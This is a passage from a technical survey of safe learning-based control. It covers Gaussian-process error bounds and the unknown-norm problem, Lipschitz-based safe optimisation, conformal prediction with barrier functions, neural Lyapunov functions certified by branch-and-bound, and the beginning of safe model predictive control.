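| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm 2.5, too small | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm 10, correct | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Norm 20, too large | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer with one machine has only one function. The average of 0.86% over a hundred functions with the norm of 2.5 therefore does not show that the guarantee held, even though it is below the 1% limit. With the correct norm, none of a million runs included an unsafe setting, although the guarantee allowed up to 10,000 to do so. The valid intervals were thus wider than necessary, and almost a third of the runs did not start. Doubling the norm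 as a precaution raised this share to more than two thirds.

These tests used SafeOpt on functions of one variable, so they do not give a failure rate for the pendulum learner. The pendulum learner builds its intervals in the same way, so those intervals can fail for the same reasons. But its check includes a margin for the spacing between grid points, and a wrongly certified state does not always lead to a fall.

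### The unknown norm

A valid multiplier requires a bound B on the norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a value for B from realistic engineering knowledge. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that is larger for functions that oscillate rapidly. This helps an engineer judge which of two functions has the larger norm, but not whether B should be 5 or 50 for a particular motor.

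Measurements give only a lower limit on a function's norm, such as the earlier 1.26 for a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. The function may oscillate between two readings, which can make its norm arbitrarily large, so further readings can raise the lower limit but never provide an upper one.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on such a bound. The objection also applies to the 2017 safety theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, because its multiplier contains the same B. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) and *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) describe the problem as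 still open.

Some researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) builds such an estimate into safe optimisation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and uses its algorithm to tune a policy on a real inverted pendulum. Measurements alone can't give an upper limit on the norm, so any such guarantee needs a further assumption about which functions are plausible. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples, and calls the unknown norm a severe obstacle to using these error bounds in practice.

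Other work has improved the error-bound formulas. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound that holds with certainty when the noise is bounded. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a simulated safe-control task, where the controller's success rate depended on the bound used. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of runs that never start, but they can't correct a value of B that is too small.

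### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. Suppose the function has Lipschitz constant L and the measurement error is at most E. After a reading y at setting x, the algorithm adds every setting x′ with

y − E − L |x − x′| ≥ h

to its safe set, where h is the threshold. With h = 0, L = 2, E = 0.1 and a reading of 0.5, this covers all settings within 0.2 of x. The proof takes one line: the true value at x is at least y − E, and over the distance to x′ it can fall by at most L |x − x′|.

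The guarantee is deterministic, and if L and E are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose where in the safe set to measure, so β becomes a tuning parameter that does not affect safety. Fiedler and colleagues used β = 2 in LoSBO and got better final performance than with valid intervals. They do not prove how far LoSBO explores, and they suspect that it explores poorly in some cases.

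In these tests, L is the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid, plus 10%. The zero in the table therefore shows the result when L is correct, but an engineer would have to find L without knowing the function.

Knowing a Lipschitz constant L is no harder than knowing a bound B on the norm, because B provides a value for L. For the bell-shaped kernel, L is at most B divided by the length scale, a bound of 71 for the test functions. A Lipschitz constant does not provide a norm bound, so LoSBO assumes less.

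An engineer can sometimes derive a bound on the Lipschitz constant from physics. Gravity contributes (g/l) sin θ to the angular acceleration of a pendulum of length l, and the slope of this term is at most g/l. For the half-metre pendulum that is 19.6 per second squared, and an engineer who knows the length to within 10% can use 21.8 as the bound. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest using detailed simulations to find a bound. Dry friction is harder, because the force jumps when the motion changes direction, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

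In controller tuning, settings near the edge of stability can be the difficult ones. For example, if the closed-loop system x⁺ = ax starts at 1 and the cost is the sum of all squared states, the cost equals 1/(1 − a²). Its slope with respect to a is 1.8 at a = 0.5, 50 at a = 0.9 and 5,000 at a = 0.99. No finite Lipschitz constant L holds for all stable settings, so to choose a valid L the engineer must already know a range of settings that stays away from the edge.

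Data cannot determine L either. The steepest slope between two readings gives only a lower bound on L, just as readings give only a lower bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L would also require measurements, which must be safe too. The advantage of L is that an engineer can relate it to a physical rate of change and argue about whether a given value is reasonable.

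The weaker assumption also makes each reading less informative. In the earlier scalar example, the certified edge moved less with only a Lipschitz constant than with a known cubic form.

### Treating the function as a random draw

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid the norm by assuming that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is Gaussian. They imagine a grid of M points with spacing τ and choose the multiplier

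√(2 ln(M/δ)).

This keeps the probability of a failure at one or more grid points below δ. Lipschitz constants of the function and the posterior mean, and a bound on how fast the standard deviation changes, extend the interval to inputs between the points.

On an interval of length 4 with τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 5.1. A grid ten times finer raises it only to 5.5 and adds no computing time, because the grid is used only in the proof. For a grid of 3 million states, as in the pendulum experiment, the multiplier would be 6.2. The theorem covers one data set at a time, so a learner that updates its model 50 times would have to divide δ among the updates, which raises the multiplier to 6.8, even without accounting for the different actions.

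The function's Lipschitz constant, L, can come from prior knowledge or from the random-draw assumption. For a bell-shaped kernel with length scale 1 and prior standard deviation 1, on an interval of length 2, the formula based on that assumption gives L = 52 at a failure probability of 1%. This value is very cautious, because the slope of a random draw at any one point has a standard deviation of only 1. But the error bound multiplies L by τ, so a finer imaginary grid, which makes τ smaller, offsets the large L.

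Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, defend the random-draw assumption. They argue that the norm assumption is too restrictive, since a random draw from the Gaussian process has a finite norm with probability zero. Because fitting the kernel to sparse data alone can make the intervals too narrow, they also constrain the fit so that the model allows values and slopes as large as the engineer expects.

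The resulting probability covers both the random draw of the function and the noise. The guarantee would still hold if the interval failed on every data set for one machine in a hundred but never for the others. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues consider the guarantee unsuitable for a fixed machine that must not fail. The owner of a single machine also can't test whether its dynamics are a typical draw from the chosen process.

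### Unknown kernel settings

The random-draw bound also requires the correct kernel, including its length scale. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) assumes only a prior distribution over the length scales. It uses the data to compute a range that contains the true length scale with probability 1 − δ, and uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale in that range. With a short length scale, a reading provides little information about distant inputs, so the interval widens quickly away from the data.

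If the bound for a known length scale holds with probability 1 − ρ, the combined bound holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). With both failure probabilities at 5%, this is about 90%. This probability is taken over the draws of the length scale and the function and over the noise, so it also depends on the engineer's prior over length scales.

The proved multiplier is very large. It contains the term 2‖y‖/s, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared readings and s is the noise standard deviation. With 50 readings of size 1 and s = 0.1, this term alone is about 141, and the formula multiplies it by a factor that grows with the range of possible length scales.

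Capone and colleagues therefore set β = 2 in their experiments, citing common practice in safety-critical work. Their multiplier is the square root of β, so the interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean. On a robotics data set with 5,000 training points, 2% of the test points fell outside their interval, compared with 98% for an ordinary Gaussian process. On house prices with 50 training points, 19% fell outside their interval, compared with 41%. Allowing for unknown length scales clearly helped, but the experiments did not test the proved bound. The percentages also count individual test points, whereas Fiedler and colleagues counted a whole data set as a failure if the function left the interval anywhere.

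### Conformal prediction for learned dynamics

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the model's past errors. Given 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, it uses the 98th smallest error as the width. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next error has at least a 98% probability of being within this width. The method needs no norm, Lipschitz constant or kernel. The probability applies to one new prediction, averaged over the inputs that may occur, so it may be lower than 98% at some states.

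A learning robot breaks the exchangeability assumption, because its model and policy change and lead it into new states. In a framework from July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, therefore use an adaptive version. It adjusts the working failure rate αₖ after every step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η (α − eₖ),

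where α is the target rate, η the step size, and eₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the width and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers αₖ and so widens the next interval, while a success narrows it slightly. (Their text describes the effect of a success the wrong way round.)

Summing these updates over T steps shows that the share of failures equals α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(ηT), where αₜ₊₁ is the working rate after the last step. If the rule makes the interval unlimited whenever the working rate drops below zero, the working rate stays bounded and the share of failures approaches α, whatever the data. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the failures may all occur at the most dangerous moments. No action can pass a safety check while the interval is unlimited.

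Zhou and colleagues apply the width to a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Their controller picks the action closest to the planner's proposal for which

predicted h(x⁺) ≥ 0.3 h(x) + width.

If the true h(x⁺) is at least 0.3 h(x) at every step, the safe set is forward invariant. According to the paper's theorem, this inequality holds with probability 1 − α at each step, but the adaptive rule guarantees that rate only on average across steps. Even if the inequality did hold with probability 98% at each step, it would still fail an average of twice in every hundred steps.

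The simulations went better than that. In 100 training runs with α = 0.02, a cart-pole system stayed in its safe set throughout every run, and a quadrotor did so in 98. Without the added width, the cart-pole stayed safe in 19 runs and the quadrotor in none. The margin in the barrier condition may be one reason for the good results. If h(x) is 0.5, the condition requires h to be at least 0.15 at the next step, so h can fall short by up to 0.15 and the state will still be in the safe set. The quadrotor's 98% matches 1 − α only by coincidence, because it is the share of whole training runs, each with many steps, that stayed safe. The cart-pole's safe set restricts only the cart's position and speed, so a run in which the pole fell over could still count as safe.

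## Neural networks that fit the shape of the region of attraction

A quadratic v can leave much of the region of attraction uncertified, even when the dynamics are known exactly and every state can be checked. The certified region is a sublevel set of v, and the sublevel sets of a quadratic function are ellipses, or ellipsoids when there are more than two state variables. If the region of attraction has another shape, the machine cannot explore the states outside the largest ellipse that fits inside the region, however much data it gathers.

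Several independent copies of the scalar system x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ show how much of the region of attraction this mismatch of shape can leave uncertified. Each copy converges to zero exactly when it starts between −1 and 1, so the region of attraction is a square for two copies and a cube for three. The largest ellipsoid inside this region is the ball of radius 1. The sum of squares v = x₁² + x₂² + … certifies the interior of this ball, and no quadratic function can certify a larger region.

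| State variables | Share of the region of attraction in the largest ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 1.6% |

Higher powers fit the corners of the square better. For two copies, v = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ certifies 93% of the square, and x₁⁸ + x₂⁸ certifies 98%. But an engineer must know the shape of the region before choosing such a function, and that shape is seldom obvious for a nonlinear machine with a limited motor.

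### A network that is zero only at the origin

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause let a neural network learn the shape. Their starting point was sum-of-squares programming, which writes v as a quadratic function of a list of monomials, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂³. The engineer chooses the monomials, and they limit the shapes that v can take. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, a network φ replaces the list. It turns the state into several numbers, and v is the sum of their squares:

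v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x).

This sum is never negative. For v to be zero only at the origin, φ must map the origin, and no other state, to zero. This holds if each layer maps the zero vector, and no other input, to zero.

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies an activation function to each entry. Activation functions such as tanh are zero only at zero, so they cause no difficulty. The matrix can, because one that shortens its input always sends some nonzero input to zero. The single row (1, −1), for instance, sends (1, 1) to 0. Richards and colleagues therefore never let a layer have fewer outputs than inputs, and they build W from a square block GᵀG + εI, with any further rows below it. For a nonzero input z,

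zᵀ(GᵀG + εI)z = |Gz|² + ε|z|² > 0,

so the square block alone already keeps z from becoming zero. This holds for every G and every positive ε. Training can change G and the extra rows freely without ever spoiling the positivity of v, which leaves only the decrease condition to check. Richards and colleagues check it on a grid with a Lipschitz margin, as in the 2017 algorithm.

### Labelling the states just outside the region

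If the region of attraction were known, fitting v to it would be a classification problem. v should be below 1 inside the region and above 1 outside, and the training loss for a misclassified state grows with the distance of v from 1. A second term penalises safe states at which v rises. This term has a weight of 1,000, and it is divided by v because v is almost flat near the origin, where violations would otherwise add little to the loss.

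Since nobody knows the region in advance, the algorithm builds up an estimate of it:

1. Find the largest certified sublevel set V(c) of the current network.
2. Draw random states from the larger set V(αc), where α is a number above 1.
3. Simulate T steps from each state. Label the state safe if it started in V(c) or ends there, and unsafe otherwise.
4. Adjust the network to these labels by gradient descent, and return to the first step.

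In the scalar system with v = x², let V(c) be the interval |x| ≤ 0.7 and let α = 2.25, so the larger set reaches to 1.05. From 0.9 the state moves to 0.81 and then 0.68, so 0.9 is safe. From 0.98 the state needs five steps to get below 0.7, so with T = 3 the algorithm would wrongly label 0.98 unsafe. This error can slow the region's growth but can't endanger the machine, because every new region has to pass the grid check.

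The state diverges when it starts from 1.04. In a simulation this only produces a label, but a real pendulum would fall. Labelling deliberately starts from states that no certificate covers yet, so it needs a model or simulator. For a machine with unknown dynamics, Richards and colleagues suggest using the Gaussian process's mean prediction. Errors in that prediction would distort the shape of v, while the certificate would still have to be based on the pessimistic interval.

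Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, a limited motor and a fixed linear quadratic regulator. The network had three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds of ten gradient steps, the certified region covered most of the region of attraction, and its share was approaching 100%. It was larger than the ellipse from the regulator's quadratic function and the region from a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial, though the paper shows those two regions only in a drawing, without percentages. The sum-of-squares calculation also left out the motor limit, which puts a kink in the dynamics that polynomials cannot reproduce, so the polynomial's small region is weak evidence against polynomials in general.

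Nothing guarantees that the region grows from one round to the next. In the pendulum run, the certified level c rose and fell as it approached 1, and gradient descent can also get stuck.

If α is too small, the region grows slowly, and if it is too large, most of the sampled states are unsafe. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose α. The agent observes feedback such as the ratio of safe to unsafe samples, picks α between 1.1 and 2.0, and receives a reward for the estimated volume of the region. After 12,500 training episodes on pendulums of varying length, the agent covered more of the test pendulum's region than any fixed α tested. It expanded the region aggressively at first and later kept about half of the samples safe.

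However, Kang and Zhang dropped the grid check. They set the new level c to the highest value of v among the sampled states whose simulations were safe, so one safe sample can bring unsafe states with a lower v into the estimated region. The estimate therefore still has to be certified. Training the agent is also worthwhile only if it will serve many similar machines.

### Zubov's theorem

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies states from the inside and gives no sign of how much of the region of attraction it has missed. Zubov's theorem describes the region exactly. It concerns systems in continuous time and a function W with these properties on a set A: W is zero at the origin, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A, and tends to 1 at the boundary of A. Along trajectories it changes at the rate

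W′ = −Ψ(x) (1 − W),

where Ψ is some function that is positive except at the origin. The region of attraction is then exactly A.

The factor 1 − W explains why. It is positive inside A, so W falls and the state moves towards the origin. As W approaches 1, its rate of change tends to zero, so a state on the boundary stays at W = 1 and never enters A.

For x′ = −0.5x + 0.5x³, the continuous-time counterpart of the scalar system, W = x² is a solution. Its rate of change is 2x(−0.5x + 0.5x³) = −x²(1 − x²), which has the required form with Ψ = x². W reaches 1 at |x| = 1, so it correctly gives the interval from −1 to 1 as the region of attraction.

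For most systems nobody can guess W, but its values can be computed by simulation. Let V(x) be the squared distance from the origin, added up over the whole trajectory that starts at x. In the example, V(x) = −ln(1 − x²), which is 1.7 at x = 0.9, 3.9 at 0.99 and 6.2 at 0.999. V grows without limit towards the edge, because a state that starts closer to the edge stays near it longer before moving inwards. Beyond the edge, V is infinite. The transformation W = 1 − e^(−V) maps values between zero and infinity to values between 0 and 1, and in the example it gives W = x².

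### Training on both sides of the boundary

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem to train a neural network policy and a neural network Lyapunov function together, for known dynamics in continuous time. The policy's output cannot exceed the motor limit, and the Lyapunov network's output always lies between 0 and 1, like W.

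The first stage fits the network to Zubov's equation and to simulated values of W. A full simulation from every state would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate for a short time, in some cases only 0.01 seconds, and estimate the rest of the total from the network's value at the state they reach. Reinforcement learning estimates value functions in the same way.

The choice of training states proved decisive. The estimate collapses towards the origin if they all lie outside the region, and nothing makes it grow if they all lie inside. Random sampling fails in higher dimensions because the region fills only a tiny part of the box around it, less than 1% for a pole on a cart. Since W is close to 1 near the boundary and beyond, the current network can be used to find suitable states. Li and colleagues use gradient steps to move one batch of states until their W values fall below a threshold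 near 1, and another batch until their W values are as close to 1 as possible.

The algorithm also periodically enlarges the box by simulating trajectories from inside the current estimate and extending the box to the farthest states that the converging ones visit. If the box were fixed, a pendulum that has to swing out before it settles might leave the box, and the method would have to exclude its starting state from the estimate.

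The second stage searches for states where the Lyapunov function does not decrease, and trains on them. Li and colleagues tested each part of the method on the cart-pole and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. With random sampling, or without the first stage, no run produced a usable result. With the first stage alone, every simulated trajectory from the estimated region converged, but the search found violations in every run, so a policy can work from every state tested even when its Lyapunov function is invalid.

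### Proof by splitting boxes

Li and colleagues use branch-and-bound to prove that no violation exists, because a search that finds none is not a proof. A program computes an upper bound on the change in v over a box of states. If the bound is negative, v falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the program looks for an actual violation and, if it finds none, splits the box and checks each part separately. This concentrates the work on the difficult parts of the state space.

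In the earlier example, x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v = x², the next state from the box between 0.4 and 0.8 is at most 0.656, so the next value of v is at most 0.430. The present value is at least 0.16, so v changes by at most 0.27. This bound is positive, so it doesn't show that v decreases. Splitting the box in half gives bounds of 0.006 and 0.070, which are still positive, but all four quarters give bounds between −0.06 and −0.09, which show that v decreases throughout the box. The first bound was too high because it combined the largest next value, from the right end of the box, with the smallest present value, from the left end. Smaller boxes reduce this error. The adaptive grid of Bobiti and Lazar works on a similar principle.

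For neural networks, the program replaces each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds. It can also split by cases, such as whether a certain neuron is on or off, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Their number still grows exponentially in the worst case, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They add that a learned certificate changes what must be proved but does not remove the need for a proof.

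Like the grid check, this method cannot certify the centre of the region, and the network of Li and colleagues is also only approximately zero at the origin. They therefore prove that the function decreases along trajectories in the band between two sublevel sets, V(c₁) and V(c₂), and that no trajectory leaves through the side of the box. Both sets are then forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. If the program finds a violation close to the edge of the band, it moves c₁ or c₂ to exclude that state and keeps its results for all the boxes it has already decided.

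This proves that the machine comes close to the equilibrium and stays there, but not that it converges. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) proves convergence with a separate argument for the area near the origin. The lowest-order terms of the dynamics dominate there, so a bound on the remaining terms is enough to show that the Lyapunov function decreases. A solver then has to check only the shell outside that area.

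### Regions a hundred thousand times larger

Li and colleagues compared their regions with those of three earlier methods, averaging over five runs. The unit of each volume is the product of the units of all state variables, so the volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Largest earlier volume | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
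| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Planar aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | search found no violation |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search found no violation |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | search found no violation |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories |

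The largest volume ratio, about 150,000 for the planar quadrotor, corresponds to a region only about seven times as wide in each of six dimensions. For the cart-pole, the ratio of 330 corresponds to a region a little over four times as wide in each dimension. Each method also trained its own policy, and the earlier methods worked in discrete time. The comparison therefore measures the policy and Lyapunov function together, and a better fit to the shape explains only part of the gain.

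The evidence weakens as the dimension rises. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved that the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant by checking a band only 0.00001 wide around its edge. A quadrotor that starts in that set therefore stays there, but the proof doesn't establish whether it approaches the equilibrium.

In twelve dimensions, a longer search often still found states where the function rises, so it is not a valid Lyapunov function there. More than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. If the starting states were independent and evenly spread, this would suggest that at most about three in a million fail to converge. That bound is less reassuring for a learning algorithm than for a machine that starts at random, because the algorithm may steer the system toward exactly those unusual states.

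On the two-dimensional systems, the new program took three to four seconds per proof. dReal, which many earlier studies used to solve logical formulas with real numbers, took between two minutes and eleven hours for the same tasks. For the cart-pole, the new program took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer.

### Up to eight state variables on a graphics processor

Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes the program has to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant, from which it also derives limits on the second and third derivatives. A bound from the Lipschitz constant alone has an error proportional to the width of the box. If the program also computes the slope at the centre, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the width, so halving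 the width reduces the error to a quarter.

Their theorems show that, with four state variables, a hundredfold increase in accuracy multiplies the largest possible number of boxes by 100 million if the program uses only the Lipschitz constant, and by 10,000 if it also uses slopes. Both factors grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The times below are for the decrease condition with the smallest network in Wei et al., and for the whole proof in Li et al.

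| System | State variables | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Li and colleagues | 4 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | Wei and colleagues | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Li and colleagues | 21 hours |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Wei and colleagues | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Li and colleagues, thin band only | 58 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Wei and colleagues | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | Wei and colleagues | 9.5 hours |

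The two groups' results differ partly because they sought regions of different sizes. Wei and colleagues searched for the quadrotor's region in a box with a volume of about 1.5, which keeps the position within 0.4 metres and the tilt within 0.3 radians. Li and colleagues found a region with a volume in the millions. For the cart-pole, the certified region filled 5.4% of the box, compared with 0.2% for a linear quadratic regulator. For the pendulum, the figures were 72% and 23%.

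The program's test for success weakens its results for the larger systems. The program reports success when its bounds rule out a violation, but also when the upper and lower bounds agree to within 0.000001. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease near the centre is smaller than this tolerance, so a run that ended by the second test would not strictly prove that the function decreases.

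This work's tolerance of disturbances is its most useful feature for safe learning. The Lyapunov function must decrease under every disturbance up to a known size, which may vary with the state. Wei and colleagues point out that the error of a learned model can be treated as the disturbance. A Gaussian process interval would bound that error, and the certificate would then hold with the same probability as the interval. A valid error multiplier is still difficult to find, and in exchange for robustness, the method guarantees convergence only to a small ball around the equilibrium.

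Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach can become intractable as the dimension rises. *Hyperlyve* (2026) tries to avoid repeated splitting. A network whose neurons are either off or linear divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear within each one. The program lists these polyhedra in parallel and checks the Lyapunov conditions in each.

### Expanding the region without retraining

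A network trained on one box may also satisfy the decrease condition outside it. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore certify the training box, then check successive rings around it until one fails. The new certified region is the largest sublevel set of v that fits in the box enlarged by the rings that passed. The policy and v don't change, so the new region always contains the old one.

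Like the network of 2018, theirs is positive by construction. The most successful variant, called PLNet, sets v(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

½ μ²|x|² ≤ v(x) ≤ ½ ν²|x|².

Each sublevel set therefore contains one ball and lies inside another whose radius is ν/μ times as large. This ratio was 4 in the main experiments. A small ratio forces the regions to be round, while a large one allows elongated or irregular shapes.

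The table gives the average certified area over five runs.

| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after expansion | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On the second system, a vehicle that follows a circular path, the plain quadratic function's region had more than twice the area of the network's. The network had fitted the training box slightly better but extrapolated worse. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν/μ from 2 to 32, the roundest shapes also gave the largest regions on both systems, although they trained only one network for each setting. A more flexible function helps only where the region of attraction has a shape that simpler functions fit poorly and training reaches that part of it.

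Their pendulum may not be such a case. Its motor can exert about eight times the largest torque from gravity, so the pendulum can recover from any angle. The 2018 pendulum had an angle from which it could not recover, and this limit gave the region its shape. Ledesma Martin and Pauli prove their results by mixed-integer programming, but only for two state variables and excluding a small neighbourhood of the origin. A complete run for the pendulum, including training, took about four minutes.

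### Regions for policies that already exist

Most of these methods train the policy and the Lyapunov function together, so they don't help an engineer who already has a working policy. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) compute regions of attraction for policies that are already trained. They trained 48 policies with four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The tasks were to turn an object to a given orientation or move it to a given pose, in two or three dimensions, with between one and six state variables. At each step the policy commands a small movement, and the object moves exactly as commanded.

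After training, the goal was not an exact equilibrium under these policies. Tariq and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the action each policy took at the goal. They then tested whether the linearised system was stable, and nine policies failed. Before the correction, six of the nine had settled near the goal without reaching it, and after it the goal was an unstable equilibrium.

For the other 39, a network learned the total V of all future squared distances to the goal. This is the discrete-time version of the total behind Zubov's theorem, and it is finite exactly on the region of attraction. It satisfies

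V(x) = (distance to the goal)² + V(x⁺),

so it falls at every step by the squared distance, and the network can learn it from single steps. There is no discount factor, which avoids the trouble that discounting causes for ordinary value functions. Near the goal, where the decrease is too small for a network to learn, Tariq and colleagues used the quadratic function of the linearised system.

On 31 of the 39 policies, the network had no advantage because it and two quadratic functions each certified the whole ball of states under study. On the other eight, the network certified a larger region. The gain was more than one percentage point of the starting states on six of them, and up to 24 points for policies that control a pose. For one orientation policy, the network certified the whole ball while both quadratic functions certified almost nothing. A mismatch of shape is therefore a serious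 problem for some policies, though many don't have it.

The method is more useful when the machine changes. An actuator may deliver half the commanded movement, or push 40 degrees away from the intended direction. Once an engineer has identified such an error, they can recompute the region for the same policy. Tariq and colleagues screened 300 combinations of policy and error, and chose the 55 in which quadratic functions fell well short. In all 55, the network's region was larger than both quadratic ones, by a median of 24 percentage points. Because of this selection, the median applies to difficult cases, not typical ones.

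Interval arithmetic proved the regions correct for planar rotation, which has a single state variable. The other regions were only tested, using random samples and a search for violations. For 93 of the 94 combinations of policy and actuator, a fresh sample of a million states contained no violation inside the region. Computing one region for a faulty actuator took 2.5 to 6.7 hours on two processor threads.

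Tariq and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle under 28 combinations of policy and actuator error. They ran 200 episodes for each combination, and the vehicle never left the recomputed region. In one episode, with the thrust 40 degrees out of line, it left the region computed for the intact actuator.

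## A car that explores unknown obstacles and can always return

The pendulum algorithms of 2016 and 2017 choose a state to measure and assume that some steering method will bring the machine there. A reviewer of the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues objected that getting there may require planning. If the machine must not fail, the plan must also include a way back.

In model predictive control, the controller uses a model at each time step to compute actions for the next T steps (the horizon) that minimise a cost and respect the constraints. It applies only the first action, then reads the new state and plans again. A plan can respect the constraints for T steps and still leave a car at full speed just in front of a wall. Engineers therefore often require the plan to end in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the machine inside the set for ever.

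### Planning with sets of possible states

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to machines with partly unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, again combines a known model h with a Gaussian process for the error g. It also needs a backup policy and a safe set that is invariant under this policy. A car's backup policy could keep it near the middle of the lane at low speed.

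Under an uncertain model, a plan leads to a set of possible states that tends to grow with each step. In the earlier scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + bx³ + u, suppose b is known only to lie between 0.2 and 1. The safe set |x| ≤ 0.7 is invariant under the backup policy u = −0.7x for all these values of b. From 0.7, the action −0.1 leads to a state between 0.81 and 1.08, outside the safe set. After any fixed second action, the possible states span an interval of length 1.49. The safe set has length 1.4, so no fixed second action is guaranteed to return the system to it.

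However, the machine will observe the state it reaches, and the plan can make the second action depend on that state. If the second action is u = −1.2x − 0.69, the next state is bx³ − 0.69, which lies between −0.58 and 0.58. The machine can therefore take a measurement outside the certified region and return to the safe set one step later.

SafeMPC encloses the possible states in ellipsoids. At each step of the plan, the action is a fixed part, which the optimiser chooses, plus a correction proportional to the state's distance from the centre of the ellipsoid. To find the next ellipsoid, the algorithm linearises h at the centre, passes the present ellipsoid through the linear model and shifts it by the Gaussian process mean. It then adds a margin for each state variable,

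βσ + L_g d + ½ L_h′ d²,

where σ is the standard deviation at the centre and d is the largest distance from the centre to any possible pair of state and action. The first term covers the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second covers how much g can change over the distance d, given its Lipschitz constant L_g. The third covers the curvature of h, where L_h′ is the Lipschitz constant of its slopes. The algorithm encloses the result in a new ellipsoid, which usually includes some states that the machine cannot reach, so long plans become very cautious.

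In 2019, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended this work in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They also derived a margin that uses the slope of the Gaussian process mean. This margin requires Lipschitz constants only for known functions, so the engineer no longer has to supply L_g. The guarantee still depends on a valid β.

### Why one stored plan is enough

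A plan is feasible if every ellipsoid satisfies the state constraints, every possible action stays within the motor's limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the safe set. If the optimiser fails to find such a plan at the next step, SafeMPC continues with the stored plan, dropping the action it has just taken and adding the backup policy at the end.

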